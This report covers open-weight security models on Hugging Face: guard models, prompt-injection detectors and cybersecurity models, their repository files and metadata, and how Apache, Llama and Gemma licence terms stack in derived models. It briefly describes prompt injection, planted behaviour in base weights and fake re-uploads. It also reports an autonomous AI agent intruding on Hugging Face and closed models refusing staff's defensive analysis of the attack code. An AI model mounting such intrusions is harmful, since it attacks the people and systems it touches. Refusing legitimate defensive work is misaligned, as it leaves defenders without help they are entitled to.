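# Open-weight security models on model hubs: licences, download counts and supply-chain risk

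## Security models and what a model hub stores

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its makers also publish their data and code. A security model is a model trained further for safety or security work, such as screening what people type into a chatbot or helping an analyst sort software vulnerabilities. Many security models are open-weight, and people usually get them from a model hub, a site where they can search for and download model files. The largest hub is Hugging Face. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026, and Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, give 2.9 million for July.

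Anyone with an account can add to that number. A company that wants to use one of these models therefore needs to check which licence terms apply, what the download count shows, who published the files, what code runs when they load, and what the model has inherited from its base model.

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. A checkpoint is one saved set of those numbers. Fine-tuning takes an existing checkpoint, the base model, and continues training it on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. This can take very little computing. Storey and McCardle (2026), in *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, fine-tuned a small detector on 546 examples in 56 seconds on a CPU. The small amount of computing needed partly explains why hubs hold so many models, and why most security models are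 built on someone else's model.

### Guard models and cybersecurity models

A guard model reads text and classifies or filters it. One of the simplest is a detector from the security company Protect AI. The company fine-tuned Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 184 million parameters, to label benign text 0 and prompt injections 1. A prompt injection is text written to make another language model do something its operator did not intend. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports 99.93% accuracy on Protect AI's evaluation dataset. On 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, accuracy fell to 95.25% and precision to 91.59%, so roughly one alarm in twelve was false. The detector works only in English, and Protect AI advises against running it on system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to a model) because it raises false alarms there.

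Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released on 22 April 2026, finds personal data. OpenAI (2026) started from a language model it had pretrained to write text and replaced the output layer, which picks the next word, with one that labels every token (a word or piece of a word) in a single pass. The labels cover eight categories, including names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of a passage and for a passage one token long. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 33. A decoding step then scores whole sequences of labels, which rules out impossible ones such as an "end" with no "beginning". The model has 1.5 billion parameters, but only about 50 million are active at a time because it routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks.

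Privacy Filter's categories are fixed, and an organisation that defines them differently has to fine-tune the model again. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models avoid this by taking a policy, written by the operator in plain language, as an input alongside the content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum with its own rule on posts about cheating. The model reasons through the policy and returns a verdict along with its reasoning, and the forum can reword the rule without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes enough time and computing power to make it hard to run the model on everything on a platform.

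Other large makers' models fall between these designs. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, trained its Qwen3Guard models on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses to classify text in 119 languages and dialects as safe, controversial or unsafe. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 8B has preset criteria, such as jailbreak attempts and profanity, and also accepts the user's own. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard are also guard models.

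A cybersecurity model is a language model trained further on security text to help with security tasks. In one common test, CTI-RCM, the model has to identify the general type of flaw that caused a specific vulnerability, based on a description of it. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, for example, is classed as an out-of-bounds read. Cisco built *Foundation-Sec-8B* (2025) by continuing to pretrain Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text from the public web. The CTI-RCM score rose from 66.43 to 75.26, above the 72.66 of a Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters. The score on multiple-choice security questions rose less, from 64.14 to 67.39, and remained below the larger Llama's.

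CyberSecQwen-4B, a 2026 hackathon entry, was much cheaper to make. Its training set had about 14,776 records, according to Featherless' *CyberSecQwen-4B* (2026), a page from a model-hosting company. The makers' blog post, Hugging Face's *CyberSecQwen-4B*, reports that the model scored 0.6664 on the same kind of vulnerability test, up from 0.519 for the base model, and that they had removed all overlap with the test questions before training. Both projects' scores are their makers' own measurements, and the test settings may differ, so comparing each model with its base is safer than comparing the two models with each other.

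### Why defenders run the weights themselves

The most obvious reason to run a security model locally is to keep data private. A personal-data filter on someone else's server has to receive the details it is meant to hide. OpenAI makes this point about Privacy Filter, which can mask text before it leaves the user's machine. Incident reports and details of unpatched vulnerabilities are just as sensitive, and Cisco intends its model for local deployment where data security and regulatory compliance are the priority. A local model also works on a network with no outside connection, unlike an externally hosted service.

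Cost matters most for guard models, because a guard may have to process every message, so its running cost grows with traffic. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total compute for safety reasoning. To reduce this, it uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the expensive model should process. Anyone with the weights of two suitable models can do the same. Models can also be adapted to specialised tasks. On one such task, OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) from 54% to 96% by fine-tuning it on a small amount of data.

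Hugging Face found another reason to use open-weight models when an autonomous AI agent mounted a sustained intrusion against the company. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with closed frontier models, but the models refused, so they finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. Defenders' questions often resemble attackers' questions, and users of a hosted model depend on how its provider distinguishes between them.

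Local weights can become outdated because they do not change after download. Foundation-Sec-8B's training text ends at 10 April 2025, and Cisco recommends giving the model current threat information with each question.

### One repository, file by file

The *CyberSecQwen-4B* repository is a simple example, with only eight files totalling 8.06 GB. The weights file, `model.safetensors`, takes up 8.04 GB, which is about what four billion parameters need at two bytes each.

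The weights are only numbers, and software needs the small files to use them. `config.json` (1.59 kB) describes the architecture, such as the number of layers and their width. `tokenizer.json` (11.4 MB) holds the table for converting text into numbered tokens and back, and `tokenizer_config.json` (695 bytes) holds the tokenizer's settings. With the wrong tokenizer, good weights produce nonsense. `generation_config.json` (212 bytes) sets defaults for generating text, and `.gitattributes` (1.57 kB) holds settings for the version-control system.

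`chat_template.jinja` is just 226 bytes long and easy to overlook. It is a template program that wraps a conversation in the markers used in the model's training, which show where one turn ends and the next begins. Using the wrong format can break a guard model without any error message. OpenAI trained its safeguard models on a format called harmony and warns in the *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* card that they will not work correctly with any other.

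The last of the eight files, `README.md` (20.3 kB), is the model card. It has a machine-readable header, described below, followed by text on what the model is for, how its makers trained it and where it fails.

The hub labels the model Apache-2.0, but the repository does not contain the licence text. This is fairly common. OpenAI's *privacy-filter* also has no licence file at the top level of its repository, although OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, the base model for the smaller safeguard model, does have one. In Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, a contributor proposed adding a licence file "as per Tag", so the label came before the licence text.

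A repository's contents also vary with the model's job. The Privacy Filter repository has no chat template because the model labels text rather than conversing. It has a calibration file for the decoding step and a signature file, `model.sig`, which few repositories include. The main weights file takes up 2.8 GB of the 17.4 GB total. Most of the rest is in two folders, one of which holds a second copy of the weights in ONNX, a format that other software can run.

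### The metadata header and who writes it

The header at the top of a model card is a short block of named fields. In the card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* the important ones are these:

```
license: apache-2.0
base_model:
- openai/gpt-oss-20b
base_model_relation: finetune
```

The hub uses these fields for the licence label, the search filters and the family tree on the model's page. OpenAI leaves out another field here, `datasets`, which can name the training data. It also named no datasets in Privacy Filter's card, and a user opened a discussion titled *Add data attribution section for AI transparency* to ask for them.

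It is up to the uploader to fill all of this in. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* recommends a model card but does not require one. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that if the uploader names a base model without stating the relation, the hub infers it. Sometimes an outsider proposes the missing details. In *Add metadata and improve model card*, nielsr, a Hugging Face staff member, proposed a licence and a base model for someone else's model, which the owner could accept or ignore.

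None of these steps includes a check. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the base-model field as optional and unverified, and cite an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of models on the hub had no documented parent. Even careful publishers fill in only part of the header. Protect AI's page links seven training datasets, but the card's count by licence totals 22.

### Four kinds of derived model

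A derived model is any model made from a base model, and Hugging Face recognises four kinds. Since May 2026, its search page has had a switch that hides all four, leaving only the original base models (Hugging Face, 2026).

A fine-tune is a full set of weights after further training. The hub also lists Foundation-Sec-8B as a fine-tune, although Cisco trained it on 5.1 billion tokens, far more data than the 546 examples Storey and McCardle used.

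An adapter stores a small correction to the base weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. The usual method, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original's 16.8 million. The repository is therefore tiny, but the user also needs the base model to run the adapter. IBM publishes LoRA adapters in its Granite Guardian family. A repository tagged "lora" may still hold a full model. CyberSecQwen-4B has this tag, but its 8.04 GB file is a full set of weights because its makers merged the adapter into the base model before publishing.

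A merge combines the weights of several models, usually fine-tunes of the same base, by arithmetic and without new training. One method, task arithmetic, multiplies the difference between each fine-tune's weights Wᵢ and the base weights W₀ by a chosen factor λᵢ, then adds the results to the base, giving W₀ + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − W₀).

A quantisation stores the same weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. ree2raz's *CyberSecQwen-4B-AWQ* uses four bits per weight, which reduces CyberSecQwen-4B from about 8 GB to 2.7 GB. Lower precision also degrades the model, in ways that depend on the method. ree2raz recommends this version for multiple-choice questions and general chat, and a second four-bit version, in the GGUF format, for classifying vulnerabilities. Most quantisations are made by people other than the model's developer. According to The AI Wire, Qwen itself had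 published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the hub.

### Eight security models compared

The April 2026 counts for OpenAI's safeguard models come from the company's page on the hub, where the figures are rounded. The labels for the Qwen and IBM models come from two model catalogues, Featherless' *Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B* (2025) and LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*. A dash means there is no dated count.

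| Model | Maker | Base model | Parameters | Licence label | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | Apache-2.0 | 50,400 (April 2026); 5,595 (August 2026) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | Apache-2.0 | 42,900 (April 2026) |
| Privacy Filter | OpenAI | unnamed OpenAI checkpoint | 1.5 billion | Apache-2.0 | – |
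| deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2 | Protect AI | Microsoft DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | Apache-2.0 | 228,378 (May 2025) |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Apache-2.0 | 11,613 (March 2026) |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | IBM | granite-4.1-8b | 8 billion | Apache-2.0 | – |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Cisco | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Apache-2.0 | 6,128 (April 2026) |
| CyberSecQwen-4B | Hackathon team | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 4 billion | Apache-2.0 | – |

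The licence is the same for every model in the table, but the base models' terms differ. Foundation-Sec-8B, for example, is built on Llama, which Meta releases under its own licence. The smallest model has by far the most downloads. This fits the pattern across the hub, where models under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire. A download count is of little use without a date, since the count for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b fell to about a ninth of its earlier level in four months.

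### From the base maker to the user

Alibaba trained the base model for CyberSecQwen-4B. Samuel Mulia, whom ree2raz credits as the author, fine-tuned it and published the result under the account athena129. The hackathon's organisation account holds a copy that the hub marks as a duplicate, and ree2raz has published compressed versions under a third account. A user who searches for the model's name may find any of these uploads.

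The base maker trusts a body of training text too large for anyone to read through. The fine-tuner trusts that the base weights contain no planted behaviour and that the base maker had the right to license them as it did. Mulia's project also used question-and-answer pairs that a stronger model had written, so it relied on that model's accuracy too. A re-uploader, who publishes a copy under an account other than the maker's, has only the fine-tuner's word for how the training went and which terms apply. If the re-uploader also converts the files, neither the base maker nor the fine-tuner has seen that step.

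The user has to trust all of them, and also that the files under a given account are the ones the maker released. The scikit-plots account, for instance, hosts *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a copy of OpenAI's model. Featherless' *zen-guard-gen-8b* (2026) is Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B repackaged under another name. Both may be there only for convenience. But a fake Privacy Filter has also appeared on the hub, and a fake can carry a familiar name and a copied model card as easily as an honest copy can.

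## Working out which licence terms apply

All eight models in the table above are labelled Apache-2.0, a software licence from January 2004. Anyone who downloads one needs to know what the licence allows and whether the publisher had the right to apply it to everything in the file. The second point causes more trouble because most security models contain weights that another company trained.

### Apache-2.0, clause by clause

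SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, a page from a project that gives licences standard short names, reproduces all nine sections of the licence. In Section 2, every contributor grants users a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence to copy, change, sublicense and distribute the work worldwide, free of charge. A model's maker can release the next version under stricter terms, but a company that has built a product on the current version keeps its rights to that version. The section does not limit commercial use or the purposes a model may serve.

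The patent licence in section 3 is narrower than it looks. It covers only patents that a contributor can license and that the contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or combined with the work to which the contributor submitted it. Sinclair, in *Licence Profile* (2010), a lawyer's reading of the licence, notes that this seems to leave out patents that only a later modification would infringe. Suppose a model's maker holds a patent on a method for handling longer documents but did not use the method in the published model. A user who adds the method gets no permission from section 3. The section also does not cover patents that outsiders hold. In the card for its larger safeguard model, OpenAI promises that developers can build without "patent risk", but the licence does not guarantee that.

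Under the Apache licence, users who sue, claiming that the work infringes their own patent, lose their patent licence for it on the day they file. Their copyright permission appears to survive, because the clause mentions only patent licences, although Sinclair reads it as ending the whole licence.

Section 4 matters most to people who publish derived models. Anyone who passes on the work, changed or unchanged, must:

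- give recipients a copy of the licence;
- put a prominent notice on each file they have changed;
- keep the original's copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices;
- pass on the attribution notices in the original's NOTICE file, if it has one.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* advises putting the copy of the licence in a file called LICENSE, and a label in a repository's metadata does not count as a copy. The condition that changed files carry a notice was written for source code and fits weights badly, because people don't open a file of several gigabytes to read a comment at the top. Publishers usually describe their changes in the model card, which is probably within the spirit of the condition, although the wording requires a notice on the file itself. All four conditions apply only to someone who distributes copies, so a company that runs a guard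 model only on its own servers does not have to meet them, even if it has paying customers.

The same section lets people who modify a work choose different terms for their modifications, or for the modified work as a whole, as long as they still meet the conditions for the original. Under section 5, anyone who submits a change to the project licenses it under Apache-2.0 unless they state otherwise.

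Section 6 does not permit use of the maker's trademarks, except to describe where the work came from. A fine-tuner can state that a model descends from Qwen3Guard but cannot sell it as a Qwen product. Renaming is allowed, so the zen-guard repackaging of Alibaba's guard model does not break the licence just by using a new name, provided it keeps the notices.

Sections 7 and 8 provide the work "as is", leaving the user with the risk and contributors with almost no liability for damage. Section 9 allows a distributor to sell a warranty or support, but only on its own behalf, and the distributor must protect the other contributors from any resulting claims.

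Section 7 of Apache-2.0 disclaims warranties, so a user who relies on a guard model under this licence has no legal promise that it blocks anything. The disclaimer also covers title, meaning that the publisher does not guarantee that it owns what it is licensing. The licence defines a licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised. If a stranger uploads a company's private model with an Apache-2.0 label, people who download it in good faith therefore have no licence. Apache-2.0 also does not mention training data, so a user cannot infer from it that the maker had permission to train on the text it collected.

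### Whether copyright covers weights at all

The Apache licence is written for a "work of authorship" with a "copyright owner", and it is unclear whether a file of weights is such a work. Copyright generally protects what people create, but an automatic procedure sets the billions of numbers in a checkpoint to fit the training text. However, people choose the data, the architecture and the training settings, and the law already protects some things that machines produce from human work, such as compiled programs. The answer may differ between countries.

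If copyright does not cover weights, people can copy them without copyright permission, and the conditions that Apache-2.0 attaches to that permission become largely unenforceable for the weights. Those conditions would still apply to the repository's code and documentation, and the patent licence would be unaffected. A fine-tuner's own licence would be similarly hard to enforce over the new weights, since fine-tuning, like the original training, is automatic.

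Some model makers also rely on contract law. Meta's Llama licence binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or who uses or distributes the model. The terms for Google's older Gemma models define the model as the listed weights "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", which seems meant to cover people who download a re-uploaded copy. It is harder to argue that someone agreed to a contract they never saw, but a company loses little by following the terms. Adding a notice file takes a few minutes, while ignoring the terms risks a lawsuit to test whether they apply.

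### MIT, Llama, Gemma and behavioural-use licences

The MIT licence is shorter than Apache-2.0 and allows the same commercial uses. It requires only that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Its main disadvantage is that it does not mention patents. Sinclair explains that lawyers have to infer from the wording and common practice whether such a licence grants patent rights.

Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License is much more demanding. The security company CrowdStrike reprints it in full on the *Legal Notices* page of one product's documentation. The licence permits commercial use, except by companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Meta released the model. A small company that grows past that number later stays within the licence. Unlike Apache-2.0, which does not license the maker's trademark, Meta's licence requires use of the Llama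 name. Anyone who distributes the model, or offers a product or service containing it, must supply the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". A model trained from Llama, or on text that Llama wrote, must have a name beginning with "Llama".

Meta may also terminate the Llama licence if a user breaches any term, and the user must then delete the model. The litigation clause is wider than Apache's. It covers any intellectual property claim over Llama or its output, not only patent claims, and it ends the whole licence. A newspaper that sued on the ground that Llama copies its articles would lose the right to run Llama as soon as it filed.

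Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, apply to Gemma models before Gemma 4. Google counts offering a model through a web service as distribution, so a company that only hosts Gemma has duties to its customers that it would not have under Apache-2.0. Anyone who distributes a Gemma model must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable term in their agreement with users. The definition of a derived model includes any model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights.

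A day after that revision, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache-2.0 instead of these terms. A guard model built on Gemma 2 or Gemma 3 stays under the older terms, so the licence depends on the Gemma generation. Meta has split its range by size instead. In August, it released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache-2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model under a custom licence "with limited commercial terms".

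Behavioural-use licences allow people to copy and modify a model but ban specific uses. The best-known family is OpenRAIL, whose licences require anyone who distributes the model, or a model derived from it, to impose the same bans. The Llama and Gemma terms are similar but list the banned uses in a separate policy.

| Licence | Commercial use | Field of use | Naming | What passes to derived models |
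|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache-2.0 | Allowed | No limits | Maker's trademarks only to describe origin | Licence copy and notices |
| MIT | Allowed | No limits | No rule | Copyright notice and licence text |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Allowed, except for the very largest companies | Meta's acceptable use policy | Name starts with "Llama"; "Built with Llama" on display | Agreement, notice file, use policy, naming rule |
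| Gemma terms (before Gemma 4) | Allowed | Google's prohibited use policy | No right to Google's trademarks | Agreement, notice file, use limits as an enforceable term |
| OpenRAIL family | Usually allowed | List of banned uses | Usually no rule | The same list of bans |

### Why terms stack in a derived model

A fine-tuned checkpoint stores only the sum of the base weights and the changes made by fine-tuning, so a user cannot take one without the other. The fine-tuner can license whatever rights exist in the changes, but can license the base weights only as far as the base model's developer allows. The user therefore needs permission from both parties and must meet both sets of conditions.

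A user finds the terms by tracing the checkpoint's lineage back to the first base model and reading the licence and notice files at each step. The conditions from every step apply together, and where two licences differ on the same point, the stricter term applies.

The licence terms that apply to a derived model depend on what kind it is. A merge takes on the terms of every model that went into it. An adapter is easier to separate from its base, and Apache-2.0 does not count works that "remain separable" as derivative. But whoever runs the two together needs both licences, and Meta's naming rule applies to any model trained using Llama, which probably includes an adapter. Someone who quantises a model has little or nothing of their own to license, so the original terms still apply to the smaller file.

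Some publishers state clearly which licence covers each part of a release. For example, one Hugging Face repository offers Llama 3.1 as a llamafile, a Mozilla format that packs weights and the software to run them into one program. The model card lists the software under a permissive licence and the weights under Meta's licence and use policy.

A company that redistributes a model can add its own licence terms. NVIDIA's online catalogue lists three documents for Meta's Llama Guard 4: NVIDIA's trial terms for the online service, NVIDIA's own licence for the model, and Meta's Llama 4 licence. NVIDIA also applies its Open Model Agreement to Muse Glimmer, whose base is under Apache-2.0. The terms for a model can therefore depend on where a company downloads it, so it is worth keeping a record of the source with the files.

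### The Foundation-Sec family

A model's licence label can be far from its full terms, as Cisco's cybersecurity models show. Cisco's card for the Llama-based Foundation-Sec-8B, released in April 2025, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, without qualification. Two later cards from Cisco's hub account, fdtn-ai, replace the licence name with "See NOTICE.md": *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct* (August 2025) and *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning* (January 2026).

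The notice Cisco published with version 1.1 places Llama 3.1 under Meta's Community License and Cisco's changes under Apache 2.0, a simple example of the stacking rule. The sentence covering Cisco's changes also names the April 2025 base model, which suggests that "Apache 2.0" on the base model's card only ever covered Cisco's own part.

When Cisco launched the Instruct model, it described the licensing less carefully, saying the weights were "under a permissive license" and inviting readers to run them on their own premises with "no licensing constraints". A customer who believed this would have missed Meta's use policy, the naming rule and the possibility of termination. Cisco may have a private agreement with Meta that relaxes some of these terms for itself, but the notice mentions none, and customers could not assume that such an agreement would cover them.

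A company that uses Foundation-Sec only for its own analysts has few formalities to deal with. It has to keep within Meta's use policy and, as under any use of Llama, cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over what the company does with it. Redistribution is where the work starts. Someone who fine-tunes the Instruct model and publishes the result should, for Meta's part:

1. include the full text of the Llama 3.1 Community License;
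2. add a "Notice" text file with Meta's prescribed attribution line;
3. display "Built with Llama" on the model's page or in its documentation;
4. begin the new model's name with "Llama".

For Cisco's layer, redistributors should include the Apache-2.0 text, keep Cisco's copyright line and state which files they changed. The metadata label should not be `apache-2.0` alone, because that describes only one of the two layers.

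Cisco's own naming may not satisfy the fourth step. The base model's formal name, Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-base-8B, begins with "Llama", as Meta requires, but the repository name, which is the one people use, does not. It is up to Meta whether a formal name inside the model card is enough. A redistributor can avoid the question by putting "Llama" first in both names.

CrowdStrike's page is a useful example for commercial products. It opens with "Built with Llama" and Meta's copyright line, then gives the whole agreement. It also credits two outside datasets, one under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution and has its own conditions for adapted versions.

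Following Cisco's safety advice can add another set of licence terms. Cisco recommends a safeguard such as Llama Guard, which raised the Instruct model's score on HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, from 91.98% to 99.25%. Llama Guard comes with its own Llama licence. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a classifier for text and images under the Llama 4 licence. The matching use policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025* reproduces under the category "Proprietary Free", withholds the licence for multimodal models from people living in the European Union and companies based there. A security team in the EU therefore has no licence to run Llama Guard 4 itself, even if it only gives the model text.

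### Two labels that match their base

CyberSecQwen-4B is a simpler case. Its makers' post, *CyberSecQwen-4B*, states that the Qwen base model and their synthetic training data are both under Apache-2.0, so the label is correct for both layers. Only the copy of the licence required by section 4 is missing.

The owner of the "teacher" model that wrote the synthetic data may place conditions on its output, and the new model's licence cannot override them. If the teacher were a Llama model, the new model's name would have to begin with "Llama". If it were a Gemma model covered by the older Gemma terms, the new model might count as a derived model. A user who wants to be sure which terms apply has to find out which teacher the makers used.

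OpenAI's safeguard models also have the same licence as their base models, with a usage policy added. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as available under Apache 2.0 "and our gpt-oss usage policy", and an OpenAI help page on the base models makes commercial use subject to the same policy. The policy is very short for something that sounds like a behavioural-use licence. The policy file in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* is 201 bytes, while the licence file is 11.4 kB. The version for the smaller model, OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY*, has two sentences, one expressing the hope that people will use the tools safely, responsibly and democratically, and one in which the user agrees "to comply with all applicable law".

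The policy has little practical effect, since users have to obey the law anyway. At most, it might let OpenAI also treat a crime committed with the model as a breach of contract. It does not obviously change the Apache licence, whose terms are defined as those in its own nine sections. It is also unclear whether people who redistribute the model must include the policy. Apache-2.0 requires them to keep copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices, and a promise to obey the law is none of these. In *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, the user Kenan023214 removed the file from a repository that contained it.

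### Whether dual-use models should have use restrictions

A model that sorts vulnerabilities for a defender can also help an attacker pick one, and Apache-2.0 gives the maker no legal means of objecting to that use. Cisco's model cards list malware and phishing as out-of-scope uses, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that such lists are not legally binding. Meta's policy supplies binding restrictions for Cisco's models. CyberSecQwen-4B has none, and the Featherless page *CyberSecQwen-4B* notes that the model has had no reinforcement learning for safety either. People who favour restrictions want the maker to have at least a contractual right to act against misuse without waiting for a prosecutor.

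Those who favour permissive terms reply that restrictions hinder defenders. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, bans creating malicious code, and Cisco reports that its own teams use the Instruct model to simulate attack paths and "craft custom payloads" for testing. The ban appears under a heading about breaking the law or violating other people's rights, so authorised testing is probably allowed, but a cautious lawyer might hesitate. The policy also bans military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, which could be read to cover a power company using Llama to triage alerts from its control network. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers, government agencies and others with a prohibited or doubtful use to send a detailed request, but that is slow for a team in the middle of an incident. Hugging Face's staff were in the middle of one when closed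 models refused to analyse the code that had attacked them.

Permissive terms also make security models easier to test. Testing a guard model properly means trying to defeat it, and testing a cybersecurity model means asking it for things it should not provide. Researchers can do both under Apache-2.0 without first working out whether the licence bans such tests.

Google argued that moving Gemma to Apache-2.0 would let developers build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". By the day of the announcement, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, all under the older terms. These figures give only limited support to the idea that restrictions hold back adoption, though many of those people may never have read the terms. A standard licence probably mostly helps organisations that have a lawyer review each model before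 anyone can install it, including many of the banks, hospitals and public bodies that need security models.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for restrictions. The Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models (2024) catalogued the policies of ten leading developers. All ten published what they permit and prohibit, but only three disclosed how they enforce the rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Those figures come from a 2023 index and include developers that run models on their own servers, where they can see what users ask. A developer that releases open weights cannot see what people ask the copies they download. Google reserves the right to restrict misuse of older Gemma models "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to do this to a file on a disconnected machine. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone who is already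 using a model to commit a crime.

Use restrictions have some effect on companies between a model's developer and its users, such as hosting services and software vendors. These companies are easy to identify and have something to lose, and Google's terms require them to pass the restrictions on to their customers. A developer can also cite a breach when it asks a hub to remove a derived model built for fraud. Few developers describe their enforcement, so it is unknown how often this happens. On present evidence, use restrictions mainly affect organisations that intend to obey them, which in security are mostly defenders.

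## Checking a licence label against the files and training data

The rules in the previous section are useful only to someone who knows which licences are involved. Most people rely on the licence label, which is unverified. It may cover only the fine-tuner's changes, as with Foundation-Sec-8B, or have no accompanying licence text. The check below starts with the label because each step depends on the one before it.

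### The check, step by step

1. Read the label. Open the model card's header, copy the `license` field, and note the date and the commit identifier, which marks that exact version of the repository. Publishers do change labels. vquilonr, in *How this can be Apache-2.0 if it used Emilia as dataset*, asked the makers of one model how its label fitted the terms of its training data, and they replied that they had changed the licence to CC-BY-NC, which bans commercial use.
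2. Find the licence text and notices. Look for files called LICENSE, NOTICE or COPYRIGHT, including in subfolders, and then read the card itself. Confirm that the text is the licence on the label and write down the copyright holder's name. ScanCode, a free tool that recognises licence texts, can do the comparison. If there is no text, try the discussion pages. When mrfakename, in *License*, asked a team at Hugging Face about an unlabelled model, the answer was "you can assume it's Apache 2.0". A reply like that is worth saving, because it may be the only evidence of permission.
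3. Follow the base model's licence. Open the repository named in the `base_model` field, repeat the first two steps there, and continue back to the first model in the lineage. An empty field does not mean that there is no base model.
4. Follow the declared datasets. Take the names from the `datasets` field and from the card's text, and look up each dataset's terms at its original source, since a copy on the hub may lack them. The label `other` means that there are custom terms to read.
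5. Record conflicts and gaps separately. A non-commercial dataset behind an Apache-2.0 label is a possible conflict, and may call for a lawyer or a different model. A missing licence file or an unnamed dataset is a gap, which the publisher can often fill if asked.

### Protect AI's detector as an example

An outside contributor, iamankit, submitted the licence file for Protect AI's prompt injection detector about a month after the first commit, as a pull request (a proposed change that the owner can accept or decline). Protect AI accepted it, and the file is now in the main version of the repository. The contributor had no rights in the weights and so could not license them, but the model card already listed the licence as Apache 2.0, so the file only added the text of a licence the company had already chosen.

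The other steps turn up more problems:

| Step | What a user finds | Gap or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Apache-2.0, the same as in the card's text | None |
| Licence text | A LICENSE file, added later | None |
| Base model | DeBERTa-v3-base, which Microsoft labels MIT | No separate file with Microsoft's MIT notice |
| Datasets | 22 counted by licence, 7 of them named | 15 unnamed, including 6 with "No License (public domain)" |

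The last entry in the table combines public domain status, which lets anyone use a dataset, with the absence of a licence, which normally leaves the dataset under its creator's full copyright. Protect AI does not name the six datasets, so users cannot tell which description is right. In *Details of training dataset(s)*, timesler asked the company about the training data and its licences. The reply cited a balance between "transparency and confidentiality" and pointed back to the card.

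The company was more open about its first detector. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* names 12 training datasets. A copy of that card on another site also has a notice that some of the data may be under non-commercial terms. Protect AI advises users to check before using the model commercially, which they can do because the datasets are named.

### How often the licence text is missing

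Protect AI's repository is now unusual in having a licence file. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, measured how many models have one. They began with the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", along with their base models. They traced these back to their declared training datasets and forward to applications on GitHub. To confirm that an application used a model, they parsed its Python files for code that loads the model, since a model's name might appear only in a comment. This gave 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application.

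In 28,724 of the chains, all three stages had a permissive licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). The researchers ran ScanCode on the licence files and READMEs from these chains and counted a licence text as present if at least 90% of it matched.

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
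| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

95.8% of the permissively labelled models lacked the licence text. Large publishers did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of the 116 from Google had the licence text.

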